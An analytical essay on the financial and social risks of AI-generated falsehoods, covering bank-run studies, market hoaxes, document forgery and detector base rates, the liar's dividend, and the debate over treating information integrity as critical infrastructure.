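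Deposit insurance gives customers little reason to run on a bank if their balances are below the insured limit, because they could lose access to their money for a few days but not the money itself. Britain guarantees up to £120,000 per person at each bank, and the United States up to $250,000. Central banks can also lend to a sound bank against its loans, so that it does not have to sell them cheaply.

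These protections are weaker for companies and wealthy people, whose balances often exceed the limit. More than 90% of the deposits at Silicon Valley Bank were uninsured when it failed in March 2023. Its depositors withdrew $42 billion in 24 hours, according to a Reuters report in the Cyprus Mail. Heavy losses on the bank's bonds were a real cause for that run, but it shows how quickly customers with banking apps can act.

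False or exaggerated rumours have also caused bank runs without AI. In June 2014, customers of Bulgaria's First Investment Bank withdrew about 800 million leva (over $500 million) in a few hours after messages spread that the bank was in trouble. Another large Bulgarian bank had failed a week earlier, which made the messages easier to believe. The government provided emergency funds and the bank survived.

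### A projected run for ten pounds

In February 2025, the British research company Say No to Disinfo and the communications firm Fenimore Harper published a study of whether someone could cheaply start a bank run with generative AI. They used it to produce false headlines, imitation news sites and social media posts suggesting that customers' money was not safe. In one test, they produced 1,000 tweets in under a minute.

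They then showed sample content to bank customers. Tech Monitor reports that of 500 UK residents polled, 33.6% said they were extremely likely to move their money and 27.2% somewhat likely. The study projected that 1,000 adverts would lead at least 405 people to withdraw. The poll implies 608, so the projection seems to include some discount. At an average balance of £8,267, the 405 people would move about £3.3 million, or £10.7 million if people also passed the story on.

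The study's best-known claim is that £10 spent on social media adverts could move as much as £1 million of deposits. The figure combines average deposits, the price of adverts and estimates of how many people would see them. At the study's average balance, £1 million belongs to about 121 people. The adverts would therefore have to persuade one person to empty an account for about every 8p spent, while most advertisers struggle to get even one viewer in a hundred to click.

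The weakest part is the inference from what people said to what they would do. Respondents looked at the content because they were taking a survey, whereas most people scroll past most adverts. Saying "extremely likely" is easy, while moving a main account means redirecting a salary and bills. In a real incident, customers would also see the bank's denial and other news coverage. ABA Banking Journal's *Study suggests AI-generated ‘fake news’ could harm banks* (2025) adds that roughly 80% of respondents said they were likely to share the false content. That figure seems too high given how rarely people share news, which suggests that the other answers were inflated too.

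Two of the projection's other assumptions also make its estimate too high. It uses an average balance, which a few large accounts raise above what a typical customer holds, and it assumes that customers would withdraw everything, when some would withdraw only part. But the estimate could also be too low, because the study adds up individual decisions and leaves out the run logic described above, in which the first withdrawals give everyone else a reason to follow. For most banks, £3 million is a trivial sum. The danger would come from pictures of a queue, or from a story aimed at a few hundred companies with large uninsured balances.

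The study is therefore good evidence that the false content is cheap to make and worries people, but it provides little evidence of how many would act on it. Woody Malouf, head of financial crime at the digital bank Revolut, told Reuters that such an event was unlikely but possible, which seems fair.

### Markets: three false reports

Traders compete to act on news first, so they have a reason to trade before checking it.

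On April 23, 2013, hackers took over the Twitter account of the Associated Press (AP), an American news agency, and posted that explosions at the White House had injured President Obama. On May 22, 2023, a picture of smoke rising beside the Pentagon spread on the same platform. The picture was probably made with AI, and one of the accounts that posted it had a paid verification badge and posed as a Bloomberg news feed.

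In the third case, a false claim spread without any forgery. By April 7, 2025, share prices had been falling for days because of new American tariffs. That morning, an interviewer asked Kevin Hassett, a White House adviser, about a pause in the tariffs, and he gave a noncommittal answer. Posts on X then claimed he had said the president was considering a 90-day pause for every country except China. The television channel CNBC and the news agency Reuters repeated the claim before the White House denied it.

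| False report | Largest move in the S&P 500 index | Time to reverse |
|---|---|---|
| Hacked AP account, 2013 | Down about 1% (some $136 billion) | A few minutes |
| Fake Pentagon image, 2023 | Down about 0.3% | A few minutes |
| Tariff pause, 2025 | Up more than 8% from the morning's low to its peak, partly before the headline | Most of the gain gone within about half an hour |

Of the three falsehoods, the AI image had the smallest effect, and the crudest, a line of text, had by far the largest. Three cases are too few to prove much, but the quality of the fake seems to have mattered less than who repeated it and how eager traders were for news. A tariff pause was plausible and would have been worth trillions of dollars to shareholders. Two days later the president did announce a 90-day pause for most countries, and the index rose by 9.5%.

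The quick recoveries are evidence of resilience. Reporters work inside the White House and thousands of people can see the Pentagon, so anyone could quickly check those stories. The first traders to check made money by buying from panicked sellers, and their buying pushed prices back up. In the Pentagon case, prices had largely recovered before the local fire department posted its denial.

Some investors lose money even if the index recovers. In 2013, those whose standing orders to sell below a set price went through at the bottom kept their losses. A hoaxer who trades in advance can profit from a fall that lasts only a few minutes. In August 2000, a 23-year-old man who had bet against the technology company Emulex sent out a fake press release about its accounts. The shares lost about 60% of their value in about 15 minutes before the Nasdaq exchange halted trading. They regained most of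 it that day, but he had already made about $240,000. He later went to prison.

False claims also take longer to correct when the facts are private. Lenders to Radiant World, a trading company, were still arguing over its invoices months after the first doubts. A false claim about a bank's loans would be more like that case than a false report of an explosion in central Washington, which people nearby could check by looking.

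### Software that trades on the news

Trading firms have long bought news in formats that software can read. A simple program scans a headline for words such as "explosion" or "injured", scores it as good or bad for prices, and sends an order within a fraction of a second. Such programs and people reading the same tweet both sold during the 2013 fall. Many commentators blamed the programs, but it is hard to say how much each contributed.

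A modern AI agent, a system that carries out a series of actions by itself, could do better by waiting when it noticed that no other outlet was reporting an explosion. But if many firms used agents built on the same few models, a story that deceived one might deceive most of them at once. The market would then lack the sceptical buyers who ended the earlier panics.

Breeden (2026), the Bank of England's deputy governor for financial stability, warns in her speech *Agents of change* that AI agents that respond in similar ways to the same triggers could amplify volatility when markets are under stress. She says that trading firms mostly use autonomous AI for lower-risk tasks such as research, though this could change quickly. The Bank is working with Germany's central bank and the Bank for International Settlements on simulations to find out which features of agents lead to herding.

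Breeden wants that work to examine whether markets need guardrails such as circuit breakers or kill switches, which would limit or stop trading across the market if faulty AI models caused a meltdown. Existing circuit breakers would not have helped much in the three cases above. The American market-wide version first halts trading when the S&P 500 falls 7% below the previous day's close. The 2013 and 2023 falls were far too small to trigger it, and the 2025 move was a rise. Halting trading in a single share, as happened with Emulex, is a better model for stopping a hoax, but many bonds and private loans do not trade on an exchange that could impose a halt.

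### Why regulators put hacking first

The G20 countries created the Financial Stability Board (FSB) after the 2008 crisis to monitor risks to the world's financial system. The Cyprus Mail quotes its November 2024 warning that generative AI could let malicious actors spread disinformation that causes "acute crises", including flash crashes and bank runs.

In August 2026 the FSB's chair, Andrew Bailey, gave priority to a different danger, the potential impact of frontier AI on cyber risk. His letter to G20 finance ministers and central bank governors called this the most immediate concern for the financial system, according to Wealth Professional's *Frontier AI is outpacing finance's defences, Watchdog chair warns G20*. The FSB (2026) says in its summary of the letter that frontier AI may change the speed, scale and economics of cyber risk, which could undermine confidence across markets. In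 June, Breeden had also ranked cyberattacks first, but her view is not independent support for his because both work at the Bank of England, where Bailey is governor.

The ranking fits the evidence so far. Market hoaxes have been brief, no AI-made rumour is known to have caused a bank to fail, and AI models have clearly become better at hacking. But hacking and false information overlap. In the AP case, the hackers needed the agency's login to make their story credible.

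*Cyber risk from frontier AI poses ‘most immediate concern’* (Martin, 2026) describes a scenario from Britain's National Risk Register, the government's list of major threats, in which an attack on financial infrastructure overwrites data on hard drives. Restoring the systems could take years, and customers who no longer trusted their balances or transaction records might withdraw money on a large scale. A bank can answer an ordinary rumour by pointing to its books, but after this attack it would have no reliable books, and even an insured customer would have trouble proving how much the bank owed her.

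## What cheaper forgery does to the cost of trust

A hospital clerk who pays an invoice without phoning the supplier saves the cost of the call. A bank that lends against an invoice without writing to the buyer saves in a similar way. Whether skipping the check is wise depends on how common forgeries are, how much each one would cost, and how much checking costs.

### The checking threshold

Let *q* be the chance that a document is false, *L* the loss from acting on a false one, and *c* the cost of a check that would expose it. Accepting the document unchecked costs *q* × *L* on average, so a relying party should accept it whenever

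*q* × *L* < *c*, that is, whenever *q* < *c*/*L*.

For a £50,000 invoice and a check that takes £100 of staff time, the threshold for checking is 100/50,000, or 0.2%. If one invoice in 1,000 is false, skipping the check costs £50 on average and saves £100. If forgery becomes cheaper and one invoice in 100 is false, skipping the check costs £500 on average and still saves only £100. It is then a mistake to trust the invoice unchecked, even though it may look the same as before.

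For a company that handles a million such documents, the totals are as follows.

| Share of documents that are false | Cost of trusting them all | Cost of checking them all | Cheaper choice |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.1% | £50 million | £100 million | Trust |
| 0.2% | £100 million | £100 million | Equal |
| 1% | £500 million | £100 million | Check |

When the share of fakes rises tenfold, from 0.1% to 1%, the lowest achievable cost only doubles, from £50 million to £100 million, because checking limits the losses. But a company that didn't notice the change and kept trusting its invoices would lose £500 million. A small firm would find the change hard to notice. If it received 200 of these invoices a year, it would get a forgery about once every five years at the old rate and twice a year at the new one, and it would discover the increase through losses of £50,000 each.

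Whether a check is worthwhile also depends on the amount at stake. When 0.1% of invoices are false, a £100 check is worthwhile on any invoice above £100,000. If the share of false invoices rises to 1%, that threshold falls to £10,000. Most of the extra checks are therefore on mid-sized payments, because a careful firm already checked the largest ones and still has no reason to check the smallest.

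In this simplified model, the company knows *q*, which is the same for every document. The company bears the whole loss itself and cares only about averages. The model also leaves out delays caused by checks, although the bank Mizuho's pause for checks in 2026 held up large amounts of credit.

The model also holds *q* fixed, but forgers respond to incentives, and spot checks deter them less as forgery gets cheaper. Suppose a forger spends £5,000 on a fake that would bring in £50,000. Leaving aside the risk of prison, the forger loses money on average if the company checks more than 90% of its invoices at random. If AI cuts the forger's cost to £50, the company has to check more than 99.9% of them to have the same effect.

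The least realistic assumption is that a check exposes every fake. Ren, Shen and colleagues (2026), in *Can Loan Processors and Underwriters Spot AI-Edited Statements?*, hired three people with experience of reviewing loan documents and gave each one applicant's papers. AI agents had changed the names, addresses and identifying numbers on genuine bank statements, pay slips and tax forms. The reviewers, who did not know this, made 132 judgements, and only 14 (10.6%) cited real evidence of the forgery. All 14 involved account or taxpayer numbers that did not match. On the 31 files without a mismatch, nobody found any real evidence. Some reviewers thought the statements looked edited, but the features they pointed to were also in the originals.

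The study is very small, with only three reviewers, each paid $25 or $30 for the whole job, and it comes from a company that sells detection tools. Still, it shows how much the quality of a check matters. If a check catches only a share *d* of fakes, the threshold rises to *c*/(*d* × *L*). When *d* is 10.6%, the threshold is about 1.9%. A company with a 1% forgery rate would then do better not to check, because each £100 check would prevent only £53 of losses. Better forgeries can therefore do more damage than more forgeries, because checking no longer caps losses.

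### Why a signal has to be hard to fake

People who skip a formal check usually still look at the document. According to *Authenticity Debt and the Synthetic Content Threat Landscape* (2026), surface quality was for decades a practical proxy for authenticity. People took an email in the company's house style to be legitimate and a familiar voice to belong to someone they knew. Two classic economics papers help explain why this worked and how it can stop working.

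In 1970 George Akerlof described a market in which buyers cannot tell good products from bad. If half the used cars on sale are worth £10,000 and half are worth £4,000, a buyer who can't tell which is which will pay at most the average, £7,000. Owners of good cars who want at least £8,000 will not sell at that price. Buyers realise that only bad cars are left, and the price drops to £4,000. Honest borrowers could likewise leave the market if lenders raised interest rates to cover frauds they could not detect.

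Michael Spence suggested a solution in 1973, using education as his example. Even if a degree taught nothing useful, employers could learn something about applicants from it as long as able people found it easier to get one. More generally, a signal separates honest senders from dishonest ones if being believed is worth the effort or expense of sending it for honest senders but not for dishonest ones. A real supplier can easily mention last month's late delivery in an email because it has the records. A forger might once have needed hours of research to do the same. If AI reduces that to a minute, forgers will include such details too, and the details will no longer help the clerk tell a real supplier from a forger.

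Galdin and Silbert (2025), in *Making Talk Cheap*, tested this idea on 2.7 million applications submitted between 2021 and mid-2024 for about 61,000 small coding jobs on Freelancer.com, an online marketplace. They used a language model to score how closely each application matched the job advertised, and gave little credit for text the worker had copied from another application.

Before ChatGPT, workers who spent longer on an application tended to score higher, and employers valued higher scores. Scoring one standard deviation higher improved a worker's chances as much as cutting the asking price by about $26. By 2024, that figure had fallen to about $15. Scores were also more spread out by then, so the value of each extra point had fallen by nearly two-thirds. Among applications written with the platform's own AI tool, those with higher scores tended to have taken less time, and scores no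 longer predicted whether the worker would complete the job successfully.

Galdin and Silbert then simulated a market in which written applications carry no information. Employers in the simulation hired the most able fifth of workers 19% less often and the least able fifth 14% more often. Nobody has observed changes of this size. In the actual data, the share of jobs that led to a hire fell by only 3% and the completion rate by 1%, although the number of applications per job more than doubled.

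Employers seem to have coped by relying more on workers' reputations. Cui, Dias and Ye (2025), in *Signaling in the Age of AI*, studied the same platform around the launch of its AI writing tool in April 2023. The correlation between a tailored application and a reply from the employer fell by 52%, while the correlation between replies and workers' reputation scores rose by 22%. They found no change in overall hiring or wages. The drawback of relying on reputation is that newcomers have none. Both studies use Freelancer.com data, so their results are not fully independent. *Labor market signals* (2026), however, also estimates the effect with a model of the job market and likewise concludes that AI makes cover letters less informative.

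The move towards reputation probably extends to trade and lending, even though a job application is not a forgery and a poor hire for a $100 task does little harm. This would favour large, long-established firms in those markets. Relying on reputation would also have risks, since the oil trader Hin Leong was well established when its founder cheated HSBC.

### Detectors and base rates

If people can no longer spot fakes by looking, software might do it for them, but even a good detector produces mostly false alarms when fakes are rare. If 100 of 10,000 files are fake, and a detector is right 95% of the time on both fake and genuine files, it flags 95 of the fakes and 495 of the 9,900 genuine files. Only 95 of its 590 alarms, or about 16%, are right. At that rate, a bank that accused every flagged customer of fraud would be wrong about five times out of six.

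The same detector would be useful for deciding which files to check. It passes 9,410 files, of which only 5 (0.05%) are fake. That is well below the 0.2% threshold, so the bank can accept them without checking them. The bank spends £59,000 on checking the flagged files and loses £250,000 to the five fakes it missed. The total is £309,000, compared with £1 million for checking every file.

At 75% accuracy, the detector would miss 25 fakes, which would make up 0.34% of the files it passed. The bank would therefore have to check those files too, and would gain nothing from the detector. In this example, a detector is worth using only if it is right more than about 83% of the time.

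In most published tests on recent or real-world fakes, detectors fall below that level, although the tests use different measures. One common measure is the AUC, the chance that a detector gives a random fake a higher suspicion score than a random genuine file. Guessing gives an AUC of 50%. *Fit for Purpose?* (Lin, Lin and colleagues, 2025) tested detectors on political images and videos that had circulated on social media. The best university and government detectors had an AUC of about 75% for images and 74% for video. Paid tools generally did better but also struggled.

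*Revisiting Simple Baselines for In-The-Wild Deepfake Detection* (Castaneda, So-Tang and Gurung, 2025) reports that on another collection of real-world deepfakes, from 2024, the best commercial detector was 82% accurate, compared with 61% to 69% for three open-source ones. Better tuning alone raised one of the open-source methods to 81%, so some of the poor results reflect how people set detectors up.

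Newer fake video is harder to detect. In *DF26*, Shykula, Yermakov and colleagues (2026) made 2,420 fake clips of people speaking in public, using seven video generators released between July 2025 and March 2026. Nine academic detectors had AUCs of 76% to 94% on an older set of fakes, but only 44% to 70% on these. All nine were trained on a dataset published in 2019, and the test did not include commercial tools, so the results are better evidence of how quickly detectors can become outdated than of how well the best current ones perform.

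People identified 52.6% of the fake clips and 76.0% of the real ones. The paper calls the first figure near chance, which slightly understates their skill, since they called only 24% of real clips fake. But if 1% of clips were fake, only about 2% of the clips these viewers called fake would be fake. The clips were silent and lasted five seconds, so people might do better with longer clips with sound.

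A single accuracy figure can also mislead buyers of detection software. *VendorBench-100* (Deshmukh, Rashidunnabi and colleagues, 2026) compared 36 detectors on 100 difficult images, 79 of them fake, so a program that called every image fake would have scored 79%. Commercial services typically did best, but some detectors that were good at ranking images by how likely they were to be fake classified them poorly at their default settings. *What Do Deepfake Benchmarks Measure?* (2026) adds that benchmark scores keep rising without a matching improvement on the fakes people encounter.

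Even a perfect detector of AI content would not be enough for a lender to identify fraud, because honest suppliers use AI to write invoices and emails, and a dishonest supplier can type a false quantity by hand.

### The liar's dividend

Cheap forgery also helps people dismiss genuine evidence as fake, an advantage that the legal scholars Bobby Chesney and Danielle Citron named the liar's dividend. They argued that such denials become more believable as people learn how good fakes are.

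Schiff, Schiff and Bueno (2025), in *The Liar's Dividend*, ran five experiments with over 15,000 American adults. Participants read or watched a report of a real politician saying something offensive. Some then saw a statement, written by the researchers in the politician's name, that falsely called the story fake. One version stressed how hard it is to know what is true, while another blamed political opponents.

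When participants had read about the scandal, these denials raised support for the politician by about 0.2 standard deviations compared with silence. In the first experiment, the share of participants who opposed the politician fell from 44% to about 33%. When participants had watched a video of the scandal, the denials had a clear effect in only one of four comparisons.

AI may have contributed little to this. A plain denial that did not mention fakery worked nearly as well, and the difference was not statistically significant, so politicians may be benefiting from denial as they always have. A fact-check also removed most of the benefit in one experiment. But the result for video could be out of date. The last experiments took place in November 2022, before convincing AI video was widely available, and viewers in the *DF26* test mistook almost a quarter of real clips for fakes.

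A false denial can be useful even if nobody believes it. *Synthetic Doubt and the Integrity of Digital Proof* (2026), which is about the International Criminal Court, points out that a commander who claims a genuine recording is a voice clone may delay the trial and force the other side into an expensive dispute between experts. The Microsoft report *Media Integrity and Authentication* (Young, Vaughan and colleagues, 2026) describes "reversal" attacks that make authentic media appear synthetic, which would give a liar apparent evidence.

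A buyer who regrets an order could try to avoid paying by falsely claiming that the recorded call confirming it was a deepfake. If this happened with one genuine contract in 1,000, and each dispute cost the seller £20,000, it would add £20 to the average cost of every genuine contract. The checking model leaves out this cost because, in that model, genuine documents cause no trouble. A digital signature gives the seller some protection. There is little experimental evidence on how often people in business falsely claim that evidence is fake, or how well it works.

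### Does a larger supply of fakes do more harm?

AI can make checking cheaper as well as forgery, although the argument so far is based on a fixed cost of checking. *Generation of Programmatic Rules for Document Forgery Detection Using Large Language Models* (2025) describes a system in which language models write small programs that test whether a document is plausible. Software can compare every number in an application within seconds, whereas the reviewers in the loan study missed most of the mismatched numbers.

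If the £100 check instead cost £1 and still caught every fake, the threshold would fall to 0.002%. A company could then check a million documents for £1 million, far less than the £50 million it was losing before AI made forgeries more common.

That depends on the cheap check being as good as the expensive one. If it catches only half the fakes, it is still well worth £1. But when 1% of documents are forged, about 0.5% of those that pass are still fake, so the company would have to pay for the £100 checks too. Forgers can also run consistency checks themselves before sending a document and correct whatever fails. Confirming an invoice with the buyer is harder to evade, but it also takes up the buyer's time, which AI does less to reduce.

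Another objection is that the supply of falsehood was never the main constraint. Simon, Altay and Mercier (2023), in *Misinformation reloaded?*, argue that fears about generative AI and misinformation are overblown. False stories were already cheap and plentiful online, yet most people see few of them. Most misinformation is consumed by a small group of very active users who seek it out because they distrust institutions or are strongly partisan. AI does not give people more time to read. It also doesn't much change the cost of reaching them, which Simon, Altay and Mercier regard as a tighter limit than the cost of writing.

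They are also sceptical that better fakes will persuade more people. Photoshop has been around for decades, and fact-checkers still struggle more with real pictures taken out of context than with deepfakes. AI can help reliable news outlets too. They estimate that, because people see so much more reliable content than misinformation, AI would have to increase the appeal of misinformation 20 to 100 times as much as that of reliable content to tip the balance towards misinformation.

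Later evidence on politics mostly supports the 2023 paper. Simon and Altay (2025), in *Don't Panic (Yet)*, reviewed the 2024 elections and concluded that the predicted large effects of AI did not happen. The 2023 paper relied mainly on evidence from rich democracies, but *Perceived and Actual AI Deepfakes* (2026) found something similar in Sudan, where it examined responses to a fake recording of the army's leader, General al-Burhan, apparently ordering soldiers to occupy civilians' homes. Most people distrusted the recording, often because it conflicted with their politics rather than because they could tell it was fake. People who judge evidence this way are hard to fool with a deepfake that conflicts with their politics, but they may also reject a genuine recording that does.

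*AI-Generated Misinformation in the UK*, a study by the British fact-checking charity Full Fact and the University of Westminster, is more worrying, though less conclusive. It examined 112 false or misleading items that AI had created or altered, which appeared between January 2025 and March 2026. People in Britain saw them tens of millions of times. The researchers judged that 46 of the items (41.1%) had substantive potential to cause or contribute to specific harms, such as unrest, damage to health or financial loss, and that the other 66 had little or none.

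Those view counts suggest that some AI-made falsehoods reach a large audience. But the study rated potential harm and did not measure what people did after seeing the items. The sample was not exhaustive, and the percentages describe only the items in it. The study therefore cannot show whether AI has increased total harm.

The argument about demand is much weaker for payments and loans. People can ignore a political post, but an accounts clerk has to deal with every invoice, and a forger needs to fool only one clerk. *Misinformation reloaded?* itself mentions scams and identity theft as separate problems. Fraudsters also face limits, such as the need for bank accounts to receive stolen money, which may help explain why British losses to CEO fraud fell in 2025.

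## The case for treating information integrity as critical infrastructure

People who want governments to treat information integrity as critical infrastructure say that private losses, such as a hospital's payment of a forged invoice, have a shared cause that no firm can fix by itself. Few of them set out the whole argument, which has five premises.

1. Trade and finance run on claims that people accept unchecked.
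2. Many of those people rely on the same sources, such as a company register or a price feed, and could not quickly replace them.
3. If such a source fails, the failure therefore spreads.
4. AI is cutting the cost of falsifying information faster than the cost of checking it.
5. Private firms spend too little on protecting these sources, because much of the benefit goes to others.

The conclusion is that the state should protect these sources as it protects power or payments.

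### Who has argued for it

An early version of this case used the term "cognitive infrastructure". In OODA Loop's *America’s Most Critical Infrastructure is also Our Most Neglected Infrastructure* (2019), Bob Gourley, a former technology chief at the US Defense Intelligence Agency, defined it as people's mental capacities, the decision-making ability of organisations and government, the channels that inform them, and the education that prepares them. This definition is so wide that it is hard to say what falls outside it. A week later, in OODA Loop's *Mitigating Risks To America’s Cognitive Infrastructure*, he asked the Department of Homeland Security to designate it officially. His other proposals included counter-propaganda, school lessons in critical thinking, and a centre for sharing warnings.

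The idea soon reached the government. In November 2021 Jen Easterly, who ran the Cybersecurity and Infrastructure Security Agency (CISA), said that "the most critical infrastructure is our cognitive infrastructure". In June 2022 outside advisers recommended that CISA focus on falsehoods that could undermine critical functions, including elections, courts, the financial system and emergency response. Their recommendation was more specific than Gourley's proposal, but they also wanted the agency to consider the whole information ecosystem, from social media to talk radio.

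The London Stock Exchange Group, which sells financial data, made a commercial case for trustworthy data in the World Economic Forum's *Why the global financial system needs high-quality data it can trust*. The company sends customers around 300 billion data messages a day and warns that inaccurate ones could harm the whole economy. It wants customers to be able to trace where data comes from and the industry to agree on what "data trust" means. It asks for common standards and compatible regulations, but not for data to be treated as infrastructure. The company would profit if more buyers insisted on high-quality data.

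*Reframing misinformation as informational-systemic risk in the age of societal volatility* (Jalli, 2025) borrows the idea of systemic risk from finance and climate policy, where it means a disturbance that spreads through a network and causes disproportionate damage. Jalli wants governments to recognise online platforms as critical infrastructure. Governments could then require a platform to simulate how a false story about an election would spread through its recommendations, and to show that it could limit the damage, much as regulators test whether banks could survive a recession. *Narrative Integrity Risk* (Beall, Blask and Reynolds, 2026) proposes similar tests for financial firms, using fake videos of a firm's executives or rumours about its cash. Two of its three authors work for a company in this field.

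In Baugh's *The battle for reality* (2026), a former head of the British government's communications service treats information integrity as a matter of national security. He sees no point in protecting undersea cables and 5G networks if the content they carry undermines that security. He worries most about the algorithms that recommend content and the data that AI models learn from. He cites research that found that Chinese state-scripted news appeared 41 times as often as Chinese-language Wikipedia content in one training dataset.

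These writers want to protect very different things. A narrow version of the proposal would protect the records and systems that people and organizations rely on to check claims or carry out transactions, namely registries, company identifiers, official statistics, signing keys and payment messages. A broad version would protect what the public believes and the media and platforms that influence it. The London Stock Exchange Group is closest to the narrow version, while Gourley, Jalli and Baugh all argue for something much broader.

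### Objections to the premises

Trade and finance rely on unchecked claims, but so does almost everything else. Diners do not test their food for salmonella, and few patients send their pills to a laboratory. Firms can also sue, buy insurance or charge more interest to cover the risk. Reliance on unchecked claims therefore shows where falsehood could do damage, but not that anyone needs the state's protection. A firm can decide how carefully to check its own invoices, but it cannot audit a national company register, so the case for state protection depends on shared sources like the register.

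Most of the falsehoods described so far did not corrupt a shared source. A borrower's forged invoice deceives only the lenders who see it. News has many competing sources, so traders realized within minutes that the picture of the Pentagon was fake.

Some sources, however, have no competitor. Only one agency publishes the official American inflation rate, and only the land registry can confirm the registered owner of a house in England. Replacing such a source can take years. In 2012 regulators began fining banks for submitting false figures to Libor, an interest-rate benchmark used in contracts worth hundreds of trillions of dollars, but the main dollar version did not end until June 2023. The premise is therefore true of a fairly short list of sources, close to the list in the narrow version.

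**Failures that spread.** Jalli cites Silicon Valley Bank, where online rumours helped speed up the 2023 collapse. Beall and colleagues cite a 2024 Financial Stability Board study, which found that banks discussed more on social media before the runs suffered sharper falls in their share prices. But Silicon Valley Bank had made heavy losses, so customers who warned each other about it were largely right, and more accurate information might have started the run earlier. The link with share prices is also weak evidence, since people would talk more about banks already in trouble.

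Trade finance provides better examples. When Mizuho paused some of its invoice lending, honest clients lost credit too. The harm was far too small to debilitate a national economy, but American law defines critical infrastructure by the damage its failure would cause, even if it has never failed. An attack that overwrote banks' records, as in the British government's risk scenario, could well meet that test, though no known forgery of ordinary documents has.

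**AI makes falsehoods easier to produce**, but it also makes some checks easier, and forgers can use the same checks to correct their mistakes. It is still unclear which side gains more, and this is probably the least certain of the five premises.

The narrow case for protecting registries and payment systems does not depend much on AI, because they were worth protecting before generative AI existed. But AI strengthens the case. As letterheads and familiar voices become weaker evidence, people and organizations will depend more on registries and digital signatures, which will give criminals more reason to steal a supplier's signing key or tamper with a register. AI models that are good at hacking could help them do both.

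**Underinvestment.** Suppose a bank could join a fraud registry for £2 million a year. Joining would prevent £1 million of its own losses and £3 million of losses at other banks. The banks as a group would gain £2 million after costs, but this bank would lose £1 million, so it stays out. If every bank faces the same figures, none joins.

But many firms make money by supplying reliable information. The London Stock Exchange Group says customers' demand for its data has risen by around 40% a year since 2019. Jalli wants information integrity treated as a public good. Economists define a public good as something that nobody can be excluded from using and that one person can use without leaving less for others. A data feed sold by subscription does not meet the first condition.

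But firms mostly protect what they can charge for. A warning about a dishonest borrower is most useful to a bank's competitors, and the bank that gives it earns nothing and might be sued. Intesa's confidential report to the police about Radiant World, for example, gave Mizuho no warning. The premise therefore holds for shared warnings, but the remedy need not be infrastructure status. A law that required lenders to register the invoices they finance, or protected banks from lawsuits when they share suspicions in good faith, might achieve as much.

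### Who decides what is true

An agency that protects public belief has to decide which beliefs are false. It may be wrong, or it may call criticism of the government misinformation because that is convenient. This has been the most damaging objection to the broad version, especially in the United States.

The House Judiciary Committee's staff report *The Weaponization of CISA* (2023) opened with Easterly's remark about cognitive infrastructure and accused the agency of colluding with technology companies to censor Americans. On his first day back in office, in January 2025, President Trump signed the order *Restoring Freedom of Speech and Ending Federal Censorship* (Federal Register, 2025). In it, he accused the previous administration of using the fight against misinformation as a pretext for infringing free speech, and he prohibited the use of federal resources to unconstitutionally abridge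 Americans' speech.

Missouri, Louisiana and several individuals sued over alleged government pressure on social media companies, and a lower court ordered officials to stop. In June 2024 the Supreme Court reversed that order by six votes to three. It held that the plaintiffs had not shown the link to government action that they needed to bring the case, so it did not decide whether officials had broken the law.

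The Trump administration then settled the case, and in March 2026 the parties signed the *Consent Decree* of the U.S. District Court for the Western District of Louisiana. For ten years, the decree bars CISA, the Surgeon General and the Centers for Disease Control and Prevention from threatening five social media platforms with punishment to make them remove or suppress the plaintiffs' protected posts. All three may still tell a platform that a post is false, and the decree covers only the plaintiffs' posts.

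*What the Murthy v. Missouri and Daily Wire Consent Decrees Do—and Don’t—Establish* (DiResta, 2026) argues that politicians and sympathetic media have misrepresented this settlement as proof of censorship, when the new administration and the plaintiffs largely wanted the same outcome. DiResta is not neutral, having worked for a Stanford research group that faced similar accusations. But the decree itself states that nobody should treat it as an admission.

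A second settlement, in April 2026, bars the State Department until 2036 from funding or promoting tools intended to suppress or "fact-check" Americans' protected speech. According to DiResta, the department may still use provenance and authenticity tools on content from foreign governments and organisations. Even opponents of the earlier misinformation policy thus left some room for technology that traces where a file came from.

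Baugh says he is not calling for censorship, and requiring platforms to explain their algorithms would not remove anyone's posts. But he also wants governments to treat the quality of AI training data as a security issue, so someone would have to judge which sources are distorted. Security arguments are easy to abuse. Jalli points out that the authorities in Myanmar cited security when they shut down the internet, although in practice they were restricting free expression.

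The narrow version gives officials much less new power. Governments already decide which companies legally exist and who owns a plot of land, so protecting those records from tampering does not give a minister any say over political opinions.

A government can still corrupt its own records. Argentina understated its inflation for years after 2007, which reduced what it owed to holders of inflation-linked bonds. The International Monetary Fund censured it in 2013. In August 2025 President Trump dismissed the head of the Bureau of Labor Statistics after a weak jobs report, which he said, without evidence, was rigged. Protecting official statistics therefore requires protecting statisticians from the government, for example by fixing publication dates in advance and letting outsiders examine the methods.

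*Fighting Disinformation Demands Confronting Social and Economic Drivers* (Timcke, 2025) criticises much information integrity policy as "security theater". Timcke argues that people turn to false explanations when austerity, insecure work and failing institutions give them reasons to distrust official ones. He also asks why the field examines elections so closely but rarely scrutinises companies that misrepresent working conditions or environmental risks. This is a good argument against treating public belief as a technical system that experts can repair. But distrust of institutions does little to explain why a clerk pays a forged invoice, since the clerk's problem is trusting a document too much.

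| Objection | Narrow version | Broad version |
|---|---|---|
| Almost everything relies on unchecked claims | Survives, because it covers only a few shared sources | Does not survive, because it covers nearly all communication |
| Competing sources correct errors | Survives, because its sources have few substitutes | Survives only where one platform dominates |
| Failures have rarely spread | Survives in part, through plausible scenarios more than past cases | Survives in part, because rumours have caused harm but their share of the blame is unclear |
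| Private firms can supply reliable information | Survives for registries and shared warnings, but not for data that firms can sell | Survives in part, because platforms can profit from false content |
| Governments would decide what is true | Survives if officials cannot falsify the records | Does not survive without strict limits on official power |
| Distrust has social and economic causes | Survives, because it does not try to change beliefs | Badly weakened |

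The narrow version leaves serious harms unaddressed. It would not stop a false rumour from starting a bank run. Jalli describes false rumours about identity checks at shelters during Hurricanes Harvey and Irma in 2017, which discouraged vulnerable people from seeking safety. Emergency officials can correct such a rumour even if public belief is not classed as infrastructure, but they cannot make people listen to the correction.

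### What designation did for American elections

The United States has already given critical infrastructure status to its election infrastructure, which depends heavily on public trust. The Department of Homeland Security added it to the existing government facilities sector on January 6, 2017, after Russian interference in the 2016 election.

DHS's *Designation of Election Infrastructure as Critical Infrastructure* (2017) defines election infrastructure fairly narrowly. It lists voter databases, voting machines, polling places, storage sites, and the systems that count, audit and report votes, but does not mention what voters believe. In *Statement by Secretary Jeh Johnson on the Designation of Election Infrastructure* (2017), Johnson promised that election officials who asked for cybersecurity help would get priority, and that the government could discuss weaknesses with them more frankly.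 He also promised that the federal government would not take over, regulate or oversee elections.

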